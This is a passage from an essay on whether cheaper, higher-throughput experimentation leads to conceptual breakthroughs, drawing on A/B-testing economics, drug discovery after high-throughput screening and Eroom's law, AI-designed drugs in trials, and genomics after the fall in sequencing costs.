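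In both the mathematical and the program searches where AI systems have done well, the checker's predictive validity is close to 1 and correct solutions are extremely rare. Success in these searches doesn't show that the same approach would work where the check is a rough proxy.

### Heavy-tailed payoffs

If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of a million is only about 26% better than the best of ten thousand. Real payoffs may be much more unequal. In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare ideas are many times better than typical ones and can account for most of the total gain. If the chance of exceeding a large value *x* falls in proportion to *x*<sup>−α</sup>, the expected best of *N* draws grows roughly as *N*<sup>1/α</sup>. With α = 2, a hundred times as many candidates makes the best one about ten times better.

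Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, worked out what this implies for online companies. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who don't see it. A company with a limited number of users can run large, precise tests of a few ideas or small, noisy tests of many. They found that a few large tests are best if the tails are not too heavy, and that many smaller tests are best if the tails are very heavy.

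The dividing line is α = 3. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (2018), explains why with a rough calculation. Suppose each test has *n* users. The noise in the result is then proportional to 1/√*n*, and a cautious company adopts only ideas whose results stand well clear of it. It therefore catches the ideas whose true value exceeds some multiple of 1/√*n*. Adding up the value of those ideas under a heavy tail gives a total proportional to

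*n*<sup>(α − 1)/2</sup>.

If α is below 3, the exponent is below 1, so doubling the users assigned to one idea less than doubles the expected gain from testing it. The company therefore does better by spreading its users over more ideas. If α is above 3, small tests provide too little information to change any decision, so a company with few users should concentrate them on a few ideas.

The result requires that the average idea be harmful, so that the company adopts nothing without evidence. It also requires that an extra test use no resources except users, that the company be free to adopt every idea that looks beneficial, and that the gains add up.

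Azevedo and his co-authors estimated the tails from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, averaging around 20 million users each. For four short-run measures, including how often users found what they were looking for, they estimated α at between 0.8 and 1.3. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later draft in which the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. In that draft, testing 20% more ideas with the same number of users would raise productivity by about 17%, provided the added ideas were as good as the existing ones. The experiments that coding agents add may not meet that condition.

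Bing's engineers cared more about two long-run measures of how much people used the site. For these, α was about 4, and the 2018 draft concluded that tests of some such measures "should stay big". The same set of experiments can thus support running many small tests or a few large ones, depending on which outcome the company wants to improve. The economists also warned against applying their estimates to other settings. A companion paper, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), cites heavy tails at Facebook and eBay, which is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond Bing.

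Many small tests can be better than fewer large ones even without heavy tails. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, analysed experiments at Netflix using normal distributions. With 250 million users available and no cost per test, they found that the company should run several orders of magnitude more tests than it did. Adding users brought rapidly shrinking gains, but adding ideas of the same quality remained useful for much longer.

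But when Sudijono and colleagues let the company adopt only one of the ideas it tested, the best number of tests was much smaller. The company gains nothing from the runners-up, and noise is more likely to make it choose the wrong idea. AI developers can often combine small improvements to the data and the training method, but they usually have to choose between rival network designs. The model therefore supports running many small tests more strongly for incremental results than for choosing the next paradigm.

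A more basic difference is the kind of error. In an A/B test that measures the outcome the company cares about, the error comes from having too few users and shrinks as more are added. Scannell and Bosley define predictive validity as the agreement that would remain with very large samples, so adding users cannot improve it. A small training run can be both noisy and a poor predictor of large runs. Repeating it a thousand times would give a very precise answer about small models that might still be wrong about large ones.

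Whether heavy tails help the search for breakthroughs depends on what kind of errors small tests make. If the errors are modest, a far better idea will still stand out, so running many small tests is a good way to find it. But if the idea's advantage appears only at large scale, as much of the transformer's did, a small test may show nothing unusual, however valuable the idea is.

### Fixed and expanding pools

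All these calculations start with a given pool of candidates. Scannell and Bosley include the quality of the pool in their equations but leave the question of how to improve it to others. Let *A* be the number of candidates in the pool that would eventually succeed and *U* the number that would not. After one test,

ratio of good to bad candidates = (*A*/*U*) × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

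The true positive rate is the share of good candidates that pass the test, and the false positive rate is the share of bad ones that pass. Better tests and stricter thresholds improve the second fraction. If *A* is zero, the result is zero no matter how good the test is.

A conceptual breakthrough can change the first fraction by adding candidates that nobody had listed. Suppose someone discovers a new class of candidates whose true scores average two standard deviations above the old pool. A random member of that class has an expected true score of 2, slightly more than the 1.95 that researchers get by testing a million old candidates at ρ = 0.4, so drawing more from the old pool would be a poor substitute for finding the new class.

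Sudijono and colleagues include part of this effect. In their model, returns rise if the average idea gets better, or if the ideas become more varied while their average quality stays the same. Variety helps because the company can discard the failures and keep the unusual successes. An agent that makes a thousand small edits to one training file adds many ideas but little variety.

A breakthrough can also be a new test. Scannell and colleagues describe how drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly were impractical to develop because researchers had no good way to grow the virus in the laboratory. Replicons, pieces of viral RNA that copy themselves inside cultured cells, let researchers screen compounds and improve them. No screen of compounds could have produced this method, because a replicon is not a compound. The method counts as a conceptual breakthrough because it changed how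 a field worked, by supplying the predictive validity that the model takes as given. Scannell and Bosley suspect that the rate at which researchers create valid tests may be the main limit on drug research.

The model also does not cover breakthroughs that change what counts as a good result. If "true score" had meant agreement with the data available in 1905, even a perfect test would have given physicists little reason to prefer special relativity to Lorentz's theory.

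More experiments can still add candidates to the pool when they turn up something unexpected, as Fleming's contaminated dish did. The best-of-*N* formula leaves out this benefit because it includes only the score each experiment gives to a candidate already in the pool.

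## Drug discovery after high-throughput screening

Drug companies began to automate their search for new compounds in the late 1980s, so they have had more than thirty years to benefit. In a high-throughput screen, a robot puts a different compound in each of the hundreds or thousands of tiny wells in a plastic plate, along with a purified protein or living cells. It then measures a signal, often a faint glow, that changes if the compound has the desired effect. Researchers call the compounds that pass "hits". Chemists spend years modifying the best hits to make them stronger, safer and easier for the body to absorb. A few of the modified compounds go on to animal tests, and fewer still to trials in people.

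### What the machines sped up

Chemists used to make compounds for screening one at a time. With combinatorial chemistry, they join sets of building blocks in every possible combination. Three sets of 100 blocks can yield a million compounds (100 × 100 × 100). Scannell and Bosley cite an estimate that this method raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. They also report that the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure, which helps chemists design compounds to fit it, came to take less than a thousandth of the labour it had fifty years earlier.

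A traditional screen covers 50,000 to 500,000 compounds, according to *Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery*. In most screens, fewer than 1% of the compounds are hits. *Changing the HTS Paradigm* reports that the more complex tests on cells cost more than $1.50 per well, so a library of 500,000 compounds would cost at least $750,000 to screen. Large companies can afford to screen several million compounds, but the first paper reports that this does little to improve the results. The hits are usually weak and tend to act on other proteins as well as the intended one.

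### Eroom's law

While compounds became cheaper to make and test, new drugs became far more expensive. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and three co-authors called this trend Eroom's law. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, a reference to Moore's law, which describes the steady growth in the power of computer chips. Their main finding, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, was that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950.

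The sixty years from 1950 to 2010 contain about 6.7 such halvings (60/9). Since 2<sup>6.7</sup> is roughly 100, a dollar of research in 1950 contributed as much to new drugs as 100 dollars did in 2010, after adjusting for inflation. Over the 1980s and 1990s, each chemist's output of molecules rose perhaps 800-fold, while the trend implies that the number of drugs per billion dollars fell to about a fifth of its earlier level.

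Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* explains that drug approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 while spending grew. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, but each new drug now tends to have fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned towards rare diseases. Scannell described the change after 2010 as a modest uptick in that essay, and as "bumped around flat" in a 2026 interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*.

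The 2012 paper proposed four causes for the decline. The best known is the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to be better than the Beatles' songs, those songs were free, and nobody ever tired of them. Drug companies are in a similar position, because old medicines work as well as ever and become cheap when their patents expire. Generic versions made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today. A company therefore has little to gain from another blood pressure pill and turns to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where earlier research has mostly failed.

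The authors called another cause the "cautious regulator". After thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the United States passed a law in 1962 that required companies to prove their drugs worked. Regulators have tended to add requirements after each later scandal and have seldom removed any. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, because regulators reflect what the public expects. He said most people would not want to return to how researchers treated patients in 1950.

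Older drugs, stricter rules and the "throw money at it" tendency would have raised the cost of a new drug even without automated screening. That tendency is the habit of answering problems with more staff and bigger budgets. Research was so profitable from the 1960s until about 2000 that companies had little reason to be careful with spending. Only the "basic research–brute force bias" directly concerns throughput. It is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a compound's chances of proving safe and effective in people.

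Eroom's law shows that any contribution from screening was too small to reverse the decline before 2010. It doesn't show that screening failed, because the decline was under way decades before labs adopted screening robots and might have been steeper without them.

### Where the money goes

The low cost of screening helps explain why it had so little effect on the total. By 2010 the industry was spending more than a billion dollars on research for each new drug. If a company ran a hundred screens at $750,000 each for every approved drug, they would cost $75 million, so making them free would save less than a tenth of the total. Most of the rest pays for projects that fail, so screening could cut costs substantially only if it supplied candidates that failed less often.

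Scannell and Bosley report that drug candidates are more likely to fail in clinical trials now than in the 1970s. About 90% of the projects that reach human trials fail, even though nearly all of them had presumably looked promising in animals and cells. Failure rates are better evidence than spending per drug because higher trial costs alone don't raise them. But they still depend on approval standards, which have become stricter, and on competition from old drugs, which pushes research towards harder diseases.

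Scannell and Bosley also suggest a less obvious reason why the tests may have got worse. When an animal model predicts human responses well, researchers use it to find good drugs. Those drugs become cheap generics, companies lose interest in the disease, and the model falls out of use. A poor model doesn't lead to a cure, so researchers can keep using it for decades. The average predictive validity of the tests in use would then fall over time, even if no individual test changed. This hypothesis is hard to check, but it could explain why a large gain in throughput disappeared, since a small loss of validity can cancel it.

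It would also mean that throughput was never the main limit. Scannell notes that chemists could make a practically infinite number of compounds, and that no drug yet targets many of the known proteins and biological mechanisms. If researchers already have more candidates than they can judge, more candidates won't help much.

### How first-in-class drugs were found

Spending per drug is a poor measure of conceptual breakthroughs, because most new drugs work the same way as older ones. The number of first-in-class drugs, those with a new mechanism, is a better measure.

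Researchers look for such drugs in two main ways. In target-based discovery, they choose a protein they think matters in a disease and look for compounds that act on it. In phenotypic discovery, they look for compounds with a useful effect on a cell, a tissue or an animal, and they may not know which protein is responsible. Robots can do either kind of test, but tests on a single protein are easier to standardise, and companies largely built their screening programmes around them.

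*How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) traced the origins of 259 drugs approved in the United States between 1999 and 2008. Of these, 75 were first-in-class, including 25 biologics, which are antibodies and other large molecules usually made in living cells. Among the 50 small-molecule drugs, 28 came from phenotypic discovery and only 17 from target-based discovery, although the industry had concentrated on targets for years. Phenotypic discovery led by seven to one in drugs for the brain and nervous system, while target-based discovery led by five to three in cancer drugs.

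The pattern reversed for followers, the drugs that use a mechanism an earlier drug had established. Target-based discovery produced 83 of them and phenotypic discovery 30. About half of the phenotypic drugs were first-in-class, compared with about a sixth of the target-based ones. This comparison is partly circular as evidence that single-target testing yields incremental results, because the makers of a follower know from the earlier drug which protein to aim at and so have every reason to use a target-based method.

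Three researchers at the drug company Novartis published a new count in 2014 and reached the opposite conclusion. They looked at 113 first-in-class drugs approved between 1999 and 2013 and credited 78 to target-based discovery.

Part of the difference comes from biologics. The Novartis team included 33 of them in the target-based total, whereas Swinney and Anthony counted biologics separately. But even among small molecules, the new count had 45 target-based drugs and 33 found without a target in mind. The five extra years also contributed to the difference, because they added many target-based drugs.

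The two counts also define phenotypic discovery differently. The Novartis team used "phenotypic screening" only for tests of large numbers of compounds without a chosen target, and just eight drugs qualified. Another 25 had started from compounds whose effects on the body researchers already knew. Swinney and Anthony's phenotypic group includes the stop-smoking drug varenicline, which chemists developed from cytisine, a plant compound that smokers in eastern Europe had used for decades. The chemists had a hypothesis and did not run a mass screen.

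The drugs in both counts were also slow to arrive. The Novartis team found that a target-based drug took a median of 20 years to go from the first publication of its target or other founding idea to approval. For drugs found without a target, the median was 25 years, and all but four of them originated before 1985. Swinney and Anthony considered whether such a lag explained their result and saw little sign of it when they added up approvals year by year, but a ten-year period is too short to rule out a twenty-year lag. An idea first published in 1995 would typically reach patients around 2015, after both counts ended. The 2011 result therefore came too early to be a fair test of screening, and some of the rise in approvals since 2010 may be a delayed benefit. Scannell and Bosley instead credit the rise to modern methods, including molecular diagnostics, that made tests more valid for rare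 diseases and some cancers with simple genetic causes.

The two counts compare ways of choosing what to measure. They don't measure the effect of throughput, because neither records how many compounds each project tested. The delay of 20 years or more is still informative, because the screen accounts for only weeks or months of it.

### Drugs that began as screening hits

Defenders of screening argue that its critics expected the wrong thing. Banks, who had worked in the field since the mid-1980s, told the trade journalist McGee that it was never clear to him what screening had promised. He saw it as a way to identify "weak starting points that medicinal chemists can then evolve", and thought it could never have produced more drugs by itself. In 2011 he and other screening specialists called screening a proven tool for finding new types of chemical structure, and rejected the criticism that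 it had stifled creativity.

Several important drugs began as screening hits, including dasatinib for leukaemia and maraviroc for HIV. *Structure-Based Virtual Screening* adds nevirapine, another HIV drug, and the lung cancer drug gefitinib, although it traces gefitinib to a computer search of only 1,500 compounds. That case suggests it isn't always clear which drugs to credit to screening.

The idea behind maraviroc, the first HIV drug to block a human protein, came before the screen that led to it. In 1996 several laboratories showed that HIV usually needs CCR5, a protein on the surface of human cells, to enter them, and that people who inherit two broken copies of the CCR5 gene are highly resistant to infection. This suggested that a drug could protect patients by blocking one of their own proteins, whereas the HIV drugs of the time all attacked the virus's enzymes. Pfizer then screened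 its compound collection for a molecule that blocks CCR5 and spent years turning a hit into a safe medicine, which regulators approved in 2007. Screening supplied the starting molecule quickly, but no one would have had a reason to screen for it without the 1996 discovery.

The hepatitis C drug daclatasvir is a better example for the throughput claim. Scientists at Bristol-Myers Squibb tested a large collection of compounds on cells containing replicons, the self-copying pieces of viral RNA that had made hepatitis C practical to study. They did not choose a viral protein to target in advance. Some of the hits acted on NS5A, a protein with no known enzyme activity, which few researchers would have picked as a target. Drugs against NS5A are now part of combinations that cure most patients. The mass screen led to a new mechanism, but the test was unusually informative because a compound could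 count as a hit by disrupting any step in copying the virus's RNA.

A narrower test could easily have missed ezetimibe, a cholesterol drug approved in 2002. Chemists at Schering-Plough were trying to block an enzyme called ACAT. One group of compounds did this poorly but still lowered cholesterol in hamsters. A screen that scored compounds on ACAT alone would have rejected them, but the chemists pursued the result in the animals. Researchers identified the protein responsible for the effect only in 2004.

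### James Black's slow experiments

The pharmacologist James Black led the development of two major classes of drugs, beta blockers for the heart and H2 blockers for stomach ulcers, using tests that were very slow by modern standards. In the 1960s, researchers inferred the existence of receptors from how tissues responded to different compounds, without knowing what receptors were made of. Scannell recalls in his interview with Lubroth that the test for beta blockers probably used a piece of beating guinea pig heart. The tissue responded to everything a compound did to it, so each result reflected several biological effects at once.

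Histamine makes the stomach produce acid, but the antihistamines available when work on the ulcer drugs began did not stop it. Black concluded that the stomach must have a second kind of histamine receptor, and his team set out to make a compound that would block it. Scannell, who knows one of the chemists involved, says that the team used tests in live animals to improve some of its compounds. A single experiment could show how strongly a compound reduced acid, how the body absorbed and removed it, and what side effects it had. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds.

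By the 1990s a typical project began by searching for the compounds that bound most tightly to a single protein, and left tests in more realistic biological systems until later. In Scannell's account, early target-based projects often produced very potent compounds with other important flaws that teams found too late to fix. The team had reached a local optimum, where every small change made the compound worse even though much better compounds existed. Black's animal tests avoided this problem because they measured several properties from the start.

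Some drugs came from even fewer tests. Researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and observing the effects, according to a Drug Target Review article that Scannell co-wrote. In the early 1950s, doctors noticed that a tuberculosis drug called iproniazid lifted some patients' moods. They had only a handful of compounds to study, but they could directly observe the outcome that mattered. The method would be unacceptable today because it exposed patients to compounds that researchers had barely tested.

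Black's work shows that a few informative experiments can be enough for a conceptual breakthrough. His reasoning about the second histamine receptor changed the explanation of how the stomach makes acid, and led to the drugs. But these stories don't prove that slow experiments are better. People remember Black because he succeeded, and many equally careful laboratories found nothing. Heart rate and stomach acid are also easy to measure and work in much the same way in animals and people, which isn't true of depression or Alzheimer's disease.

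Scannell told Lubroth that although quality beats quantity, "the best thing is quality plus quantity". He is enthusiastic about companies that first work hard to find a test that captures the right biology and only then use automation or AI to run more of it. The daclatasvir screen followed that order. Scannell worries about companies that pick a test because it is easy to automate. If the biological model is poor, he says, AI trained on its data only produces wrong answers faster.

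Scannell argues that companies underinvest in better tests, despite their value, because they can't keep the benefits. Once a company publishes early trial results, its competitors learn which mechanism works and can aim at it without paying for the model that revealed it. By contrast, a company can get a strong patent on a new molecule. The result is especially clear in cancer, where around 1,500 compounds were in human trials by 2018 based on cell and animal models that, in Scannell's words, "nearly everyone involved believes to be inadequate". Company scientists also have reason to stay quiet about bad models, because managers may cancel a project if its team admits to using one.

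### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has made parts of this search faster again. Programs can suggest a target, propose molecules that fit it and predict some of their properties before anyone makes them. Scannell calls many of these tools "incredibly useful", but asks why they should raise the industry's overall productivity when cheap DNA sequencing and faster protein analysis did not. He adds that drug companies used earlier generations of similar software throughout the long decline. He thinks many areas of biology are short of good data, which take a long time to collect.

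Scannell accepts that the past may be a poor guide. When American factories adopted electricity, many of them replaced the central steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity hardly changed for decades, until owners rebuilt their factories around small motors at each workstation. Drug companies may now be at a similar early stage with AI, and he suspects that nobody yet knows what one rebuilt around AI will look like.

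Trials in people are the best evidence so far. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety, phase 2 trials look for signs that a drug works, and phase 3 trials test it in enough patients to support approval. Three results from 2025 are especially useful because AI or computer modelling contributed something different to each drug.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK, which no approved treatment for the disease targets. This case is the nearest of the three to a conceptual breakthrough. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. But each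 group had only about 18 patients, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. The trial was also too short to show whether people lived longer, so the next test is a larger and longer trial.

Recursion came closest to the throughput claim, building its business on robots that photograph huge numbers of cells and software that searches for compounds that make diseased cells look healthy. This method identified REC-994, an existing compound, as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. A phase 2 trial of 62 patients found the drug safe, and brain scans after a year suggested a possible benefit. Longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. A single failure is weak evidence about the method, since most drugs fail at this stage, but it fits the older pattern of compounds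 that look good in cells and then do little for patients.

The most advanced of the three drugs, zasocitinib, came from Nimbus Therapeutics, which designed it with software that calculates how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. The software relies heavily on physics, so some people would not call the drug AI-designed. Takeda, which bought the drug, announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials with a total of about 1,800 psoriasis patients. Zasocitinib blocks a protein called TYK2, as does deucravacitinib, which US regulators approved for the same disease in 2022. Nimbus's software therefore helped produce a successful drug for a disease where researchers already knew which protein to block.

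## Genomics after the fall in sequencing costs

Many drug screens predicted patients' responses badly, so running more of them helped little. DNA sequencing has less of this problem because the machines directly read what geneticists want to know. If higher throughput leads to new concepts in any field, it should have done so in genomics, the study of organisms' complete DNA.

### How far the cost fell

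The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded. These figures come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, which gives the full series.

| Date | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 |
| January 2010 | $46,774 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

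The cost of sequencing fell about 170,000-fold in under 21 years, halving roughly every 14 months. If it had halved every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have fallen only about 1,300-fold. The steepest drop began in January 2008, when sequencing centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. After late 2015, the cost fell more slowly than the Moore's law rate.

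NHGRI's official series on sequencing costs stops in 2022, and Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) included no later figures when it was archived in July 2026. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace the NHGRI series, because competing machines now produce different kinds of data. Companies have since advertised genomes for $100 or less, but those prices are not directly comparable with NHGRI's costs.

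NHGRI's figures also exclude some costs, including those of assembling the sequence, finding where it differs from other people's, and interpreting the differences. The 170,000-fold fall is therefore only in the cost of producing the data.

### What an association study does

In a genome-wide association study, researchers search the whole genome for places where people with a disease tend to differ from people without it. They compare DNA from the two groups at hundreds of thousands of positions or more. If 32% of the DNA copies from patients have a certain letter at one position, compared with 30% of those from healthy people, that variant may be linked to the disease. For a trait such as height, researchers test whether people with one variant are taller on average than people with another.

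Across about a million independent tests, the usual 5% significance threshold would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 5% by a million and usually accept only results that chance would produce fewer than five times in 100 million tests.

Most of these studies have not sequenced whole genomes. Tranchero (2021), in *Data-Driven Search and Innovation*, explains that the studies became practical in the early 2000s because of cheap chips that read selected positions and the HapMap, a reference map of human genetic variation. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so researchers can read a few positions and infer many others. For the same reason, a hit usually identifies a stretch of DNA, and finding the gene responsible takes further work.

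### The failure of candidate genes

Geneticists used to choose a few genes that seemed relevant to a disease and test only those. This candidate-gene approach had some successes. In one example from Tranchero, researchers correctly linked the gene IL23R to psoriasis because its protein works with that of another gene already tied to the disease.

It did much worse with depression. Many antidepressants act on the serotonin transporter, so the gene for that protein was an obvious candidate. A 2003 study reported that people with a shorter version of the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events, and hundreds of papers followed. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 candidate genes, each already studied at least ten times for depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence linking any of the specific variants to depression,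 with or without stress. As a group, the candidate genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

Small studies could not have settled the question. Suppose a variant accounts for a share *v* of the variation in a trait. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the strict threshold, a study needs about

*N* = 40/*v*

people. If *v* is 1%, 4,000 people are enough. If *v* is 0.01%, the study needs 400,000.

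A study of 500 people that tested only this weaker variant, at the usual 5% threshold, would have a 5.6% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if the variant had no effect. Even if one candidate in ten were real, only about 11% of the significant results would be true, so researchers would learn almost nothing from the study. A significant result would also make the variant look at least 77 times as important as it is, because a smaller estimated effect would not be significant with so few people.

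This is the best evidence in genomics for the claim that throughput changes concepts. Psychiatric geneticists largely abandoned an established approach and began to ask how thousands of variants combine, instead of which gene causes depression. By the definition used here, that is a breakthrough in both methods and questions.

More data worked so well because the main problem was noise. An association study compares people who have a disease with people who don't, so adding participants makes the result more accurate. Researchers needed cheap chips, but they also had to recruit the participants, such as the half a million volunteers in UK Biobank, a British medical research project.

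### Thousands of small effects

This explanation predated the data by decades. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many inherited factors, each with a small effect, could together produce the smooth range of human heights. Researchers proposed a similar account of schizophrenia in the 1960s. Large samples later showed that the explanation was broadly right for many common diseases, although some geneticists had hoped to find a few variants with larger effects.

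At first, the association studies seemed to explain too little of heritability, the share of the differences among people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Twin and family studies put the heritability of height at about 80%, but by 2009 researchers had found only around 40 relevant variants, which explained about 5% of the variation. Geneticists called the gap "missing heritability".

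In 2010, a new statistical method closed much of that gap with a sample of fewer than 4,000 people. Jian Yang, Peter Visscher and colleagues checked whether unrelated people who happened to share slightly more of their DNA were also closer in height. From this they estimated that about 295,000 common variants together explained 45% of the variation in height. Much of the heritability was therefore not missing. Most of the effects had been too small to detect one at a time, and this sample was also far too small to show which variants mattered.

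Identifying the genetic variants linked to height required enormous samples. A 2022 study of 5.4 million people found 12,111 such variants, which together explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, or about 0.003% each on average. The same variants explained only 10–20% in people of other ancestries, who made up a much smaller part of the sample.

Cheap whole-genome sequencing has since helped account for the rest of the heritability. In November 2025 a team led by Loïc Yengo reported results from the full genomes of 347,630 UK Biobank participants. Across 34 traits and diseases, their genetic variants accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from families. Rare variants, many of which the older chips miss, contributed 20 of the 88 percentage points.

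But the variants can account for a disease's heritability without explaining the disease. Most of them lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, and researchers often don't know which gene a variant affects or in which cells.

### From unexplained repeats to gene editing

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka were sequencing an *E. coli* gene when they noticed a short piece of DNA nearby that repeated at regular intervals. They could not explain these repeats, which are now called CRISPR. A few years later Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, found similar repeats in a microbe that lives in very salty water. He studied them for about a decade, although nobody knew whether they did anything.

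The answer came from the spacers, the stretches of DNA between the repeats. In 2003 Mojica compared about 4,500 spacers with sequences in public databases. Only 88 resembled anything known, but about two-thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria. One *E. coli* spacer matched a virus that infected many strains of the species but not the strain carrying the spacer. Mojica concluded that the repeats belonged to an immune system. Several journals rejected his paper before it appeared in 2005, the same year two other groups published similar findings.

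This comparison required a large collection of sequences from many laboratories. The other two groups' work also suggests that the databases had grown large enough for someone to notice the pattern soon. But the discovery came well before the steepest fall in costs. A human genome still cost at least $40 million in 2003, and by NHGRI's method of calculation, the raw sequence for a bacterial genome of five million letters would have cost about $90,000. The discovery therefore supports the value of accumulated data, but it did not depend on the machines that arrived in 2008.

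The matches were also only a clue. In 2007 scientists at Danisco, a food company that wanted to protect its yoghurt bacteria from viruses, tested the idea directly in ordinary laboratory experiments on a few strains. Bacteria that survived exposure to viruses had gained new spacers that matched those viruses. When the scientists added or removed spacers, the bacteria gained or lost resistance.

In 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jörg Vogel and colleagues used high-throughput sequencing to study small RNA molecules from a disease-causing bacterium and found one that the defence system needs in order to work. The next year, Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed in test tubes that they could direct the cutting enzyme Cas9 to a chosen DNA sequence by changing its guide RNA. Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Lithuania independently showed that it could redirect the enzyme. Several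 laboratories used Cas9 to edit human cells in early 2013.

A program that searched databases for matching sequences might have found the link between CRISPR spacers and viruses sooner, if someone had thought to run it on spacers. It would have been much less likely to produce the gene-editing tool, because the databases had no record of what Cas9 did when a chemist changed its guide RNA.

### Genetic evidence for drug targets

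The best-known drug target from human genetics, PCSK9, was also discovered before sequencing became cheap. In 2003 researchers studying French families with very high cholesterol traced the condition to mutations in this gene. Jonathan Cohen, Helen Hobbs and colleagues then sequenced it in people with unusually low cholesterol and found mutations that disabled it. In 2006 they reported that 2.6% of the Black participants in a large American study carried such a mutation. Carriers had 28% less LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, and an 88% lower risk of coronary heart disease. A drug that blocked the protein would probably have similar effects, and regulators approved two such drugs in 2015.

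Discovering PCSK9's role was a conceptual breakthrough because it revealed a new way that the body controls cholesterol. But researchers found that role by studying unusual families and then sequencing one gene. They needed relatively few people because the mutations had large effects.

Association studies have led to new treatments too. In 2007 and 2008 they linked variants in the gene BCL11A to levels of fetal haemoglobin, a form of the blood protein that normally almost disappears after birth. Laboratory work then showed that the gene helps switch off fetal haemoglobin. Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease approved in 2023, uses CRISPR to disrupt a stretch of DNA that keeps BCL11A active in blood-forming cells, so patients make fetal haemoglobin again.

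In 2015, Matthew Nelson and colleagues found genetic evidence for 2.0% of the drug mechanisms in preclinical testing and 8.2% of those on the market. They estimated that choosing targets with such evidence could double a drug's chance of success in trials.

Nelson also worked on a larger study by Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*. They took 29,476 pairs, each made up of a drug's target and a disease it was meant to treat, and compared them with 81,939 known links between genes and traits. A pair had genetic support if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. They then calculated

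relative success = success rate with genetic support / success rate without it.

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the start of human trials to the market. If 9% of unsupported programmes succeed, about 23% of supported ones do, so most still fail. For genes that cause rare inherited diseases, the ratio was 3.7. In most areas of medicine, genetic support made the biggest difference in phases 2 and 3, which test whether a drug works.

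Genetic evidence improves what Scannell and Bosley call predictive validity, because it comes from people and concerns the disease itself. Cheap genotyping, the reading of selected DNA positions, became valuable to drug companies because it gave them a better test.

The ratio doesn't measure how much genetics has helped so far. Minikel and colleagues knew the launch year for 38 of the marketed pairs that association studies supported, and 18 of these gained that support only in the year of launch or later. In those cases, the evidence came too late to have prompted the drug's development. When the genetic evidence came first, the first trial followed an average of 13 years later and approval an average of 21 years later, so many recent findings have not had time to produce a drug.

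Finding more genes also brings diminishing returns, as in type 2 diabetes. Recent association studies raised the number of linked genes from 217 to 862, but the number of marketed drug mechanisms with genetic support rose only from five to seven of the twelve. Four of the 19 genes (21%) that cause rare inherited forms of diabetes or related conditions were targets of marketed drugs, compared with two of the 645 newly linked genes (0.3%). The second figure will probably rise, since drug developers have had the least time to work on the newest genes, but even among the 217 older genes, association studies alone had pointed to just one marketed target.

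The best gene to target also depends on the type of study. NYU Langone Health's *Study Clarifies How Genetic Findings Should Be Used to Understand Disease* describes a November 2025 *Nature* paper comparing association studies with tests that add up rare, damaging variants in each gene. The two methods identify different genes. The rare-variant tests tend to favour genes that mainly affect one trait, while association studies also pick up genes with effects throughout the body, which may be riskier to block. A larger study of either type would not remove this difference.

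### The same familiar genes

*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found little sign that researchers spread their attention more evenly once they could read every gene. The 16% of genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Inequality in the number of papers per gene had stayed constant since 2000.

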